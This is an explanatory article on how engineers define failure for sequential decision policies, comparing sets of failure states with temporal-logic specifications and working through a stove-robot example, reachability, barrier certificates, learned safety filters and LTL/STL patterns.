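# Defining failure for sequential decision policies: failure states and temporal logic

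## Policies, trajectories and what a safety analysis computes

A sequential decision policy is a rule, program or model that chooses an action at each step based on what it has observed so far. Examples include the controller of a self-driving car and the software that tells a pilot to climb when another aircraft comes too close. Each action changes the situation in which the policy chooses the next, so a crash may result from many choices, and assessing the policy's safety requires looking at whole runs. Engineers do much of this in simulation because testing an unfinished system on real roads or in real airspace can be dangerous.

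Analysts must define failure before they can look for it, and two definitions are widely used. In the first, a run fails when it enters any of a set of bad states, such as those in which two aircraft are closer than some minimum distance. In the second, a run fails when the run as a whole violates a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on the order and timing of events.

### From disturbances to a distribution over trajectories

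Both definitions apply to the same kind of model. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes it compactly. At step $t$, the state $s_t$ describes the system and its environment, and the model uses it to compute what can happen next. The policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$, usually based on an observation $o_t$, perhaps from faulty sensors, rather than on the state itself. The state then changes to $s_{t+1}$. This repeats up to a horizon $T$, the number of steps over which the analyst judges the run. The run's trajectory, $\tau$, is its sequence of states, together with the actions where they matter.

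A disturbance, $x_t$, is anything in this loop that the policy does not control. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) includes the strength and direction of the wind and the moves of pedestrians and other drivers. Delecki and colleagues add sensor noise and any randomness in how the policy chooses its actions. Once the policy and the simulator are fixed, only the disturbances can vary from run to run. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) therefore represents the entire simulation as one function $f$, which turns a sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ into a sequence of states $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$.

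To say how likely a trajectory is, the analyst needs a disturbance model: a probability $d(x \mid s)$ for each disturbance in each state, built from field data or from expert judgement. The probability of a whole run is then a product along its steps:

$$p(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} D_t\,O_t\,A_t\,N_t$$

The first factor is the probability of the starting state. For every step, $D_t = d(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance given the state, $O_t$ is the probability of the observation given the state and the disturbance, $A_t$ is the probability of the policy's action given the observation and the disturbance, and $N_t$ is the probability of the next state given everything that led up to it in that step. If the disturbances account for all the randomness, the state and disturbance at each step determine the observation, action and next state, so the likelihood of a run depends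 only on the probabilities of its starting state and its disturbances. The distribution can be no more accurate than the disturbance model. For example, a model in which oncoming drivers never leave their lane assigns zero probability to every head-on crash caused by a driver doing so, whatever the policy does.

### A robot and a stove

A household robot makes a case small enough to work by hand. The robot has turned on a stove, and the stove stays on. The model has three states: the robot is in the kitchen, the robot is away, or there is a fire. At each step the state changes with these probabilities:

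| From | to "in the kitchen" | to "away" | to "fire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in the kitchen" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "away" | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| "fire" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row makes fire permanent. The policy does not appear separately because the probabilities already reflect its behavior, such as how readily it leaves the kitchen when someone calls. We can treat the disturbance as a new random number between 0 and 1 at each step. In the kitchen, a number below 0.1 sends the robot out. When the robot is away, a number below 0.5 brings it back, a number from 0.5 to 0.51 starts a fire, and anything higher leaves it where it is. Starting in the kitchen, the trajectory "kitchen, away, away, kitchen" has probability 0.1 × 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.0245.

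Failure here could mean that a fire starts, in which case the run enters the state "fire". It could also mean that the robot is away for three steps in a row, in which case three consecutive states of the trajectory are "away". A run can fail under one definition and pass under the other. The run "kitchen, away, fire" fails under the fire definition but passes under the absence definition. In "kitchen, away, away, away, kitchen", the robot leaves a hot stove unattended for three steps but nothing burns, so the run fails only under the absence definition. A manufacturer could reasonably care about either kind of failure.

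### Three tasks, and a stronger one

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks. They use $\psi$ for the property that every trajectory should have, and a failure is any trajectory that lacks it.

Falsification is the search for any disturbances at all that make the system fail:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \text{ such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

It suits the early search for unforeseen failures. Its weakness is that in many domains a failure can nearly always be found. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test vehicle's lane at the last moment. No policy could avoid that collision, so the designer learns little from a list of such cases.

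Most-likely failure analysis asks for the failure with the highest probability under the disturbance model:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}}\; p(\mathbf{x}) \text{ such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

Lee and colleagues built their method for this task and applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. They searched for the most likely ways for simulated encounters to end in a near mid-air collision, and gave their findings to the development team.

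Failure probability estimation replaces the single example with a number, the chance that a run drawn from the disturbance model fails:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, so its average over runs is the share of runs that fail. Certification calls for this kind of figure. Simulating many runs and counting the failures is the obvious method, but it may take billions of simulations when the probability of failure is near one in a billion, as Delecki and colleagues note. Much of the research on this task aims to estimate the probability with fewer simulations.

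None of the three can show that a system never fails. A falsifier that finds no failure may have searched in the wrong places, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes the common falsification frameworks as usually covering only a limited part of the failure space. Formal verification aims to establish that no run of a mathematical model of the system fails, either by a proof or by an exhaustive check, such as computing every state the model can reach. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, state the problem for one large branch of the field as deciding whether all the computations of a given system satisfy a given formula. Simulation, by contrast, checks only some of them. A variant, probabilistic model checking, examines all the states and paths of a model that includes chance, so it can also handle probabilities.

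Exhaustive methods are hard to apply to large state spaces, and Lee and colleagues observe that the people who use them often simplify the model or check only part of the system. The resulting guarantee applies only to what was checked. Automated theorem provers are also limited because failing to find a proof doesn't show that the property is false. Sampling methods need only a simulator that can produce a next state, so they can test the actual flight software as a black box.

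### The definition of failure is an input

All three formulas contain $\psi$, and none of the algorithms supplies it. Verification also depends on $\psi$, because the verifier proves that the model satisfies it. Even with the same policy, simulator and disturbance model, changing $\psi$ can change the counterexample, the most likely failure and the probability of failure. In the stove example, a falsifier that defines failure as "a fire starts" returns a run that ends in a fire, while one that defines it as "away for three steps in a row" may return a run in which the robot came home late and found everything in order.

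The subject is also taught in this order. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, explains how to formulate a validation problem before it covers falsification and failure probability. Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* covers property specification in its opening part.

Researchers define failure in quite different ways. Lee and colleagues choose a subset $E$ of the state space and end the run when the state enters it. The robotics framework *EigenSafe* (2025) instead defines a set of allowed states and treats the first exit as a permanent failure. It does not distinguish between kinds of failure, so it merges everything outside the set into a single unsafe state. Delecki and colleagues allow more flexibility by scoring the entire trajectory with a function and counting the run as a failure when the score reaches a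 threshold. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) similarly counts a run as a failure if the robot's total reward by the horizon is below a set amount, which effectively means that the robot did not finish its task. With this definition, researchers do not have to identify the moment when things went wrong, which would require separate criteria for every task.

### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

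Under that last definition, the failure is that a required event did not happen, whereas a collision is an event that should have been avoided. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, made this distinction for programs in which several processes run at once. He wrote that a safety property "states that something will not happen" and a liveness property "states that something must happen". In one of his examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer takes them out. A safety property of this program is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. An example of a liveness property is that a program with correct input eventually terminates. The distinction was a small part of the paper but the part that most influenced software engineers, as Lamport recalled in *A Retrospective of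 Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024).

"Safety" here does not refer to how much harm a violation does. The requirement that a fire alarm eventually sound after smoke appears is a liveness property, even though people may die if the alarm stays silent. A robot that never moves satisfies the safety property "never hit anyone".

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave an exact definition of liveness. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the final state forever if the run stops, and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run that satisfies the property. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be extended to a run that satisfies it, so a liveness property has no bad prefixes.

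Both candidate definitions for the stove correspond to safety properties. "Kitchen, away, fire" is a bad prefix for "no fire ever starts", and "kitchen, away, away, away" is one for "the robot is never away for three steps in a row", because returning later does not undo the absence. "The robot always comes back to the kitchen sooner or later" is not a safety property. Even after a thousand steps away, the robot may return at the next one, so no finite observation can refute the requirement.

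That holds for arbitrary sequences of states. In this model, however, a fire is permanent and keeps the robot from returning to the kitchen, so an analyst who knows the model can declare a violation as soon as the fire starts. Kupferman and Gal Vardi (2013) study such prefixes, which are bad relative to a given system, in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*. In their example, every request must eventually get a response, and the system can fall into an error state from which it sends none. A finite record alone cannot rule out a later response, but this system never sends one after entering the error state, so a record that ends there is bad for this system.

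The distinction between safety and liveness matters in practice because every simulation stops. Corso and colleagues restrict their survey to safety properties because a concrete counterexample can show that one is violated, whereas showing that a liveness property is violated takes a formal argument. The restriction excludes less than it may seem to, because a liveness property with a deadline becomes a safety property. One of the survey's examples requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds, and once that time has passed without success, nothing later can satisfy the requirement. Any other requirement that depends only on what happens up to the horizon, including the one about collected rewards, is also a safety property, since every violation is evident by the last step.

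Many requirements mix the two kinds. "The robot stays in the kitchen until the stove is off", read strictly, forbids the robot to leave early and also requires that the stove eventually go off. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of trajectories is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but there is a short direct argument. For any property $P$, let $\bar{P}$ be the set of all runs that contain no bad prefix for $P$; this is the safety part. Let $L$ contain every run except those that are in $\bar{P}$ but not in $P$. The runs in both $\bar{P}$ and $L$ are then exactly the runs in $P$. $L$ is a liveness property because every finite beginning can continue into it. If the beginning is a bad prefix for $P$, all its continuations lie outside $\bar{P}$ and hence in $L$. Otherwise, some continuation lies in $P$ and hence in $L$.

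A finite run can refute $P$ only by containing a bad prefix, and $\bar{P}$ excludes exactly the runs that contain one. Without further knowledge of the system, a simulated run therefore tests only the safety part of any requirement. The requirement to avoid a failure set has no other part, because a run completes a bad prefix as soon as it enters the set. Temporal logic can also express the liveness part of a requirement.

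## The case for a set of failure states

A set of failure states cannot express liveness properties, but engineers accept this because the failures that worry them are mostly identifiable events. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of methods for overriding a robot's dangerous actions, gives the examples of a car driving off the highway, a prosthesis forcing a joint past its range of motion and a drone falling out of the sky. It collects the states in which such things have happened into a failure set, $\mathcal{F}$, and requires that the system's state never enter it. An analyst can then judge a run by checking each state against the set, without considering how the system reached that state.

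Several fields define failure as reaching a set of states. Reachability analysis computes the states that a system can reach, and Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan's *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a set of unsafe states as the typical specification. Lee and colleagues stress-test aircraft software by searching for runs that enter such a set. In constrained reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error while keeping some risk below a limit. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) defines that risk as the probability of reaching a set of unsafe states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) mentions temporal logic as an alternative but uses conditions on the state.

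Defining failure as a set of states simplifies the mathematics. If the model's state contains everything needed to compute what can happen next, the current state determines both whether the run has failed and the probability that it will fail later. The analyst can then ignore the history and use dynamic programming, which solves the problem for short horizons first and uses those answers to solve it for longer ones.

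### The probability of entering the set

Let $p_k(s)$ be the probability that a run now in state $s$ has already failed or will enter $\mathcal{F}$ within the next $k$ steps. With no steps left, this is 1 for a failure state and 0 for any other. With $k$ steps left,

$$p_k(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in\mathcal{F}\\[2pt] \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,p_{k-1}(s') & \text{if } s\notin\mathcal{F}\end{cases}$$

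where $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the given policy and disturbance model. The second line says that a run that has not failed yet must first go somewhere, and from there it has $k-1$ steps left in which to fail. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, give the same recursion for continuous states, with an integral in place of the sum.

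For the robot that has left a stove on, let $\mathcal{F}$ contain only the state "fire". The recursion fills in this table from the top:

| Steps left | From "in the kitchen" | From "away" | From "fire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0149 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.00239 | 0.0178 | 1 |

The entry for the kitchen with three steps left is calculated from only the row above it. The robot either stays, with probability 0.9, and then has a 0.001 chance of a fire, or leaves, with probability 0.1, and then has a 0.0149 chance. The total is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0149 = 0.00239, or about one run in 418.

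We can check this by listing the paths. The paths that reach a fire within three steps are "kitchen, away, fire" (0.001), "kitchen, kitchen, away, fire" (0.0009) and "kitchen, away, away, fire" (0.00049), which add up to the same number. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the horizon, while the recursion needs only one more row for each extra step. With a hundred rows, we find that the chance of a fire within 100 steps is about 0.149.

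Failure sets are hard to compute exactly because a real system has so many possible states. Its variables, such as positions and speeds, are continuous, and the simplest approach is to divide each into intervals. With ten intervals per variable, six variables give a million combinations and twelve give a trillion. Chen and colleagues describe the exact computation as generally intractable for high-dimensional systems, and much of the work on failure sets aims to avoid this problem.

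### Margins, and states from which failure is unavoidable

A yes-or-no test of membership in $\mathcal{F}$ treats a near miss and a wide miss alike. Engineers therefore often describe the set with a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative inside $\mathcal{F}$ and nonnegative outside it. The usual choice is the signed distance, which is the distance to the nearest failure state when $s$ is outside the set and minus the distance to the nearest state outside the set when $s$ is inside it. A run fails exactly when its smallest margin is negative. Stress testers similarly rank runs by miss distance, the closest that two vehicles come to each other. Corso and colleagues call this a common guide in searches for collisions.

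The margin measures how far away failure is, but not whether the system can still avoid it. Consider a car heading for a wall at 20 meters per second, with no room to swerve and a maximum braking deceleration of 8 m/s². It needs 25 meters to stop. At 10 meters from the wall, its margin is 10, but a crash is certain. An action that violates nothing now can put the system where it can no longer avoid a catastrophe. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which extends the idea to conversations between people and AI systems, treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

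Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis finds these states by computing a value function, which in its simplest form, without disturbances, satisfies

$$V(s)=\min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s_a)\right\}$$

where $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the system takes the best possible actions. The states with $V(s)<0$ form the backward reachable set, from which the system will enter $\mathcal{F}$ whatever it does. For the car, this set contains every combination of speed and distance at which the stopping distance exceeds the distance to the wall. A designer who has to allow for disturbances can require the policy to succeed against all disturbances within stated limits, or only with a stated probability.

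In the stove example, the policy is fixed and the transitions are random, so "fire" is the only state from which a fire is certain within three steps. For such cases, *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* sets a tolerance and counts a state as safe if the probability of failure from it is at most that tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a horizon of three steps, the kitchen is safe and "away" is not.

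The value function also shows when to intervene. A safety filter is a program that checks each action a policy proposes and replaces it if necessary. Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter exists in principle. It overrides an action only if that action would immediately take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. The designer can then train the policy only for the task and rely on the filter to keep the system out of the failure set.

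### Barrier functions

A barrier certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of failure without the recursion. The analyst proposes a function $v$ that is at least 1 in every failure state and at least 0 everywhere else. From each state outside $\mathcal{F}$, the expected value of $v$ after one step may exceed its present value by at most a constant $\beta$. If both conditions hold, then

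$$p_k(s)\le v(s)+k\beta$$

The proof is by induction on the number of steps $k$. With no steps left, the bound holds because $v$ is at least 1 in $\mathcal{F}$ and never negative. Suppose it holds for $k-1$ steps. For a state $s$ outside $\mathcal{F}$, $p_k(s)$ is the average of $p_{k-1}(s')$ over the next states $s'$. Each of these values is at most $v(s')+(k-1)\beta$, and the average of $v(s')$ is at most $v(s)+\beta$, so $p_k(s)$ is at most $v(s)+k\beta$. Inside $\mathcal{F}$, the bound holds because $v$ is at least 1. Researchers have usually justified such certificates with the theory of martingales, a class of random processes. Chen and colleagues show that the standard conditions amount to a bound on the recursion, and use this to find weaker conditions that give tighter bounds.

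For the stove, let $v$ be 0 in the kitchen, 0.02 when the robot is away and 1 in a fire, with $\beta = 0.002$. From the kitchen, the expected next value is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, exactly the limit. From "away", it is 0.49 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.0198, below the limit of 0.022. Starting in the kitchen, the chance of a fire is therefore at most 0.006 within three steps (the exact value is 0.00239) and at most 0.2 within 100 steps (the exact value is about 0.149). The same two checks cover every horizon. This saves little work in a model with three states, but in a continuous model the analyst can use an optimizer to search for a polynomial that meets the conditions, as Chen and colleagues do, instead of computing a value for every state.

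Control engineers use a related tool, the control barrier function, while the system is running. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is its first use on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft, a modified F-16 fighter. Their system has a backup maneuver, such as a return to level flight. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began the maneuver now, and takes the smallest safety margin along that path, including a margin for ending in a small region already known to be safe. As long as this number is not negative, the maneuver can still keep the aircraft safe. When the number gets close to zero, the system gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of the backup maneuver.

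Over five flights and fourteen test scenarios, the aircraft stayed within its limits on g-forces, altitude and location, even when the pilot tried to break them. The method avoids computing the full backward reachable set, but it covers only escapes that use the chosen maneuver, so it may step in when another maneuver would also have worked. Hsu and colleagues note that this problem is general, since it is usually easy to find some safe set but harder to find one large enough to be useful.

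### Hazards and accidents

Someone still has to decide which states belong in $\mathcal{F}$. Safety engineers distinguish an accident, the loss itself, from a hazard, a condition that can lead to one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* defines safety as freedom from conditions that would lead to an unacceptable loss in a worst-case environment. Under that definition, the failure set would include hazards as well as accidents.

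The choice of which states count as failures can matter more than any refinement of the calculation. In the stove example, a fire is an accident and an unattended hot stove ("away") is a hazard. With only "fire" in the set, the probability of failure within three steps is 0.00239. If the set also includes "away", the run succeeds only if the robot stays in the kitchen for all three steps, so the probability of failure is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, more than a hundred times higher for the same behavior.

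Failure states can be defined as accidents, which are what people ultimately care about, but accidents are rare, and whether a hazard leads to one may depend on luck. Using hazards instead counts the policy's risk-taking as failure, even in the many runs where nobody was harmed. Aviation analysts often use an intermediate event, the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come too close without necessarily touching. Failure states can also include every state from which catastrophe is inevitable, which is how engineers often define them, according to *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025). This definition depends on the model of the system, however. Better brakes would shrink the car's failure set, but they would not change a set containing only collisions.

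*Safety with Agency* (2025), which concerns driver assistance in motor racing, defines the failure set as the states in which a car is off the track or in contact with another vehicle. The paper treats this set as part of the car's operational design domain, the conditions under which it must operate safely, and describes that domain as a kind of social contract between operators, the public and policymakers. On this view, choosing a failure set means deciding what people will tolerate, and the engineer should be able to defend that choice to them.

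### Learning the set from images

Some failures are easy to recognize but very hard to express as a formula. For example, anyone can see in a photograph that candy has spilled from a bag, but nobody has a convenient way to define the spill in terms of the positions of the candies. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore learn the failure set from labeled images.

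The method first trains a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how these numbers change when the robot acts. A classifier then learns from the labels to output a negative number for latent states in which a failure is visible and a positive number for the others. This output serves as the margin function. Finally, reinforcement learning approximates the value function using the world model's predictions, so the robot can learn to avoid spilling candy without spilling more of it.

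Nakamura and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated car with a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. Their image-based method misclassified 2.4 percent of states, mostly by marking safe states as unsafe, while a learned method with access to the true state misclassified 1.9 percent. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one failed run, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the value function turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36 to 20 percent and raised successes from 64 to 80 percent. With a filter from constrained reinforcement learning, built on the same world model, 28 percent of runs failed at one risk threshold. At a stricter threshold, 22 percent failed, but 70 percent were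 left unfinished.

When a real robot arm lifted an open bag of Skittles, the filter cut the share of runs with a spill from 73.4 to 26.4 percent, with 15 runs in each condition. Three of the four remaining spills involved a single candy. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colors, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The researchers think the likely reason is that the world model recognized these bags but could not predict how they would move.

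A camera can also miss the quantity that defines the failure. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and defined failure as wax hotter than 72°C. With both an infrared and an ordinary camera, the filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, it failed to do so in 85 percent of trials. The researchers then trained a world model to reconstruct infrared images from ordinary ones. The resulting filter ran on the ordinary camera alone and lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often earlier than necessary.

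In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show a spill only after it had happened, and the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that went on to cause one. Kim and colleagues then made the filter more cautious by using past spills to set its threshold. Full bottles then spilled in 14 percent of trials, but the filter let the robot finish the pouring motion with an empty bottle in only 18 percent of trials, compared with 60 percent for a filter that also had a touch sensor.

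The world model may also be wrong about how things move. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) guards against this by using disagreement among several networks to detect unfamiliar latent states, which it adds to the failure set. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found that the networks can all agree and be wrong. When a simulated car reached a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, the networks' disagreement hardly changed, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras show next. Their filter considers a range of latent states around the next prediction, which widens as recent errors grow, and acts on the worst state in that range. They tested four filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm that threw a tomato into a trash can. When the camera images arrived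 late, their filter rescued twice as many runs that would otherwise have failed as the best competing filter did.

An average error rate can hide where the errors occur. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, compared three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block visible only in the camera images. They set each filter's threshold so that it accepted about 2 percent of all hazardous actions.

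| Latent state used by the filter | Safe actions refused | Hazards due to the block accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the ordinary world model | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| From a world model also trained on safety labels | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| From a separate network trained only on safety labels | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The ordinary world model's latent states left out the block. Mootz and colleagues tested this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one and safe in the other. The filter built on that model gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, while the separate network's filter got 86 percent of the pairs right. A failure set learned over latent states therefore can't separate hazardous situations from safe ones unless those states include the information that distinguishes them.

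When the failure set is learned, people still choose its boundary through the way they label the data. Kim and colleagues counted a spill when more than five grains of rice were visible, whereas Nakamura and colleagues counted a single candy as one. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user shows the robot an image of what to avoid, and a threshold on similarity to that image determines how large the failure set is.

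### Order, duration and missed duties

The main objection to failure sets is that a snapshot of the physical world leaves out too much. Suppose a robot must never be away from the stove for three steps in a row. Its state is "away" after one step and after three, so a failure set that includes this state makes even the briefest absence a failure, while one that excludes it allows an absence of any length. A snapshot may also not show the order of events. A hospital robot should check a label before it hands over a drug, but once the patient has the drug, the room may look the same whether or not the robot checked.

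Duties are also difficult, because no physical event marks the moment when a required action fails to happen. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, visit the break room at least once and never enter the conference room while it is occupied. Only the conference room rule describes a set of physical states to avoid.

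People who work with failure sets reply that the state can include more than the physical scene. The car's position alone would not have been enough to predict the crash, so the model included its speed. Similarly, the stove model can include a counter of consecutive steps away, and the failure set then contains the states in which the counter has reached three. Mootz and colleagues already do something similar. Each action in their maze lasts five simulator steps, so the state at the end records whether the ball touched anything on the way. Adding this information makes the state space larger, so the table needs more columns.

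The recursion can also handle a duty with a deadline. Chen and colleagues compute the probability that a system reaches a target set within the horizon without first leaving the safe region. The calculation is nearly the same as before, but target states now count as 1 and unsafe states as 0. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability that the system misses the deadline or leaves the safe region before reaching the target.

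For duties without a deadline, Hsu and colleagues separate safety from performance by having the designer look for the policy that does the task best among those that avoid the failure set. This works well for a delivery robot, because late parcels are annoying but not dangerous. It works badly for a fire alarm, which is dangerous if it stays silent during a fire, so the designer has to set a deadline and add a clock to the state.

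## The case for temporal logic over whole trajectories

A counter or a clock in the state can capture durations and deadlines, but the engineer then has to extend the model for each new requirement. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies systems and proves their properties mathematically, prefer to keep the model unchanged and write the requirement as a formula about the whole trajectory.

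Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, brought this approach to computer science. At the time, most work on correctness dealt with programs that compute an output and stop. An operating system has no final output and is meant to keep running. Pnueli argued that correctness for both sorts of program rests mainly on two notions. Invariance means that a condition holds throughout the run, for example that two programs never use a shared resource at the same time. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another follows sooner or later, for example that the operating system grants every request. He recognized that these two notions don't cover some requirements, such as a fairness rule that if user A asks for a resource before user B does, B may not get it before A. He also set aside how quickly a response must come, which later logics address.

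In Pnueli's framework, the model consists of the system's possible states, its starting state and the steps it can take from each state, and the requirement is a separate formula. He noted that such models cover programs that drive robots as well as ordinary software. Because the formula refers only to what is true at each moment of a run, an analyst can apply it unchanged to a simulation, a recording from a real road or a redesigned policy.

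Lamport recalled in *Temporal Logic* (2010) that the subject first sounded to him like "yet another of the useless formalisms" that computer scientists were fond of. He went to a seminar on it at Stanford anyway, and later considered that one of the best decisions he ever made.

### The operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from atomic propositions, which are simple facts that are true or false in a given state, such as "away" or "fire". The usual logical signs combine them: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if ... then". Four temporal operators connect different steps of the run:

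| Operator | Name | Holds at step $t$ if |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{X}\,\varphi$ | next | $\varphi$ holds at step $t+1$ |
| $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ | always | $\varphi$ holds at step $t$ and at every later step |
| $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ | eventually | $\varphi$ holds at step $t$ or at some later step |
| $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ | until | $\psi$ holds at step $t$ or some later step, and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $t$ until then |

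A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first step. The rule that the robot must never be away from the stove for three steps in a row becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{away}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{away}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{X}\,\text{away})$$

In the run "kitchen, away, away, away, kitchen", the expression in parentheses holds at step 2 because the robot is away at steps 2, 3 and 4. Its negation fails at that step, so the whole formula fails. The model of the robot still has only three states. A program that checks the formula must store the last two steps, but the analyst doesn't have to design that storage.

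Counting steps with $\mathbf{X}$ is clumsy over long periods, and LTL cannot directly refer to quantities such as speed. Signal temporal logic (STL) addresses both problems. Its basic statements compare a real-valued function of the state with a threshold, as in "the speed is at most 50", and its temporal operators carry time bounds. $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ holds at time $t$ if $\varphi$ holds at every moment from $t+a$ to $t+b$, and $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ holds if $\varphi$ holds at some moment in that interval. $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ requires $\psi$ to hold at some moment in the interval and $\varphi$ to hold until then. With time counted in steps, the stove rule can be shortened to $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,\neg\text{away}$, which requires the robot to be somewhere other than "away" at least once in any three consecutive steps.

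A formula is unambiguous only once its operators have fixed meanings, and papers define them slightly differently. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) defines "$\varphi$ until $\psi$" so that $\varphi$ must still hold at the moment $\psi$ becomes true. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) requires $\varphi$ only before that moment. Suppose a robot must stay in the kitchen until the stove is off, and it leaves at the same step the stove goes off. The robot obeys the rule only under the second definition.

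### Seven common patterns

Most requirements take one of a few forms. The table gives formulas for seven of these forms, each with a run that violates it. Time bounds are in seconds.

| Pattern | Requirement | Formula | A run that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | No fire ever starts | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{fire}$ | Kitchen, away, fire |
| Precedence | The robot checks the label before it hands over a drug | $\mathbf{F}\,\text{give}\rightarrow(\neg\text{give}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{check})$ | Fetch, give, check |
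| Response | After smoke, the alarm eventually sounds | $\mathbf{G}(\text{smoke}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}\,\text{alarm})$ | Smoke appears and the alarm stays silent forever |
| Deadline | The alarm sounds within 10 seconds of smoke | $\mathbf{G}(\text{smoke}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\text{alarm})$ | Smoke at second 5, alarm at second 20 |
| Duration | Once the doors open, they stay open for 5 seconds | $\mathbf{G}(\text{opening}\rightarrow\mathbf{G}_{[0,5]}\,\text{open})$ | The doors open at second 10 and close at second 13 |
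| Settling | The temperature eventually stays between 19 and 21 degrees | $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}(19\le T\le 21)$ | The temperature swings between 17 and 23 forever |
| Recurrence | The robot keeps returning to the office | $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{office}$ | The robot visits twice, then stays at its charger forever |

Specifications often require more than invariance. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, covering hardware, communication protocols, avionics, databases and other systems, and matched 92 percent of them to a pattern in their catalogue. Response was the most common pattern, with 245 specifications, while precedence had 26. Another 204 required a condition to hold throughout some part of the run, or never to hold in it. Of these, 151 applied to the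 whole run, as a failure set does, though a few contained further temporal operators. By this count, a set of states described in the system's own terms could directly express at most 27 percent of the requirements.
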